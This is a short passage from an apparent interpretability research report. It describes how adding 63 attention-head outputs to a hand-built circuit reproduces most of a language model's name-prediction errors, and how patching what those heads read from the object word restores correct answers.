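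They then searched for attention outputs that would reproduce more errors when added to the hand-built circuit, without losing many correct answers. Adding 63 outputs, each from one head at one position, raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent. Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors.

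Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. For the 137 errors that the larger circuit had gained, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object word, so that "gave a bone to" was processed partly as if it said "gave a snack to". This restored the right name in 107 cases. The original account of the circuit gives the object no role, so it couldn't have predicted these mistakes.
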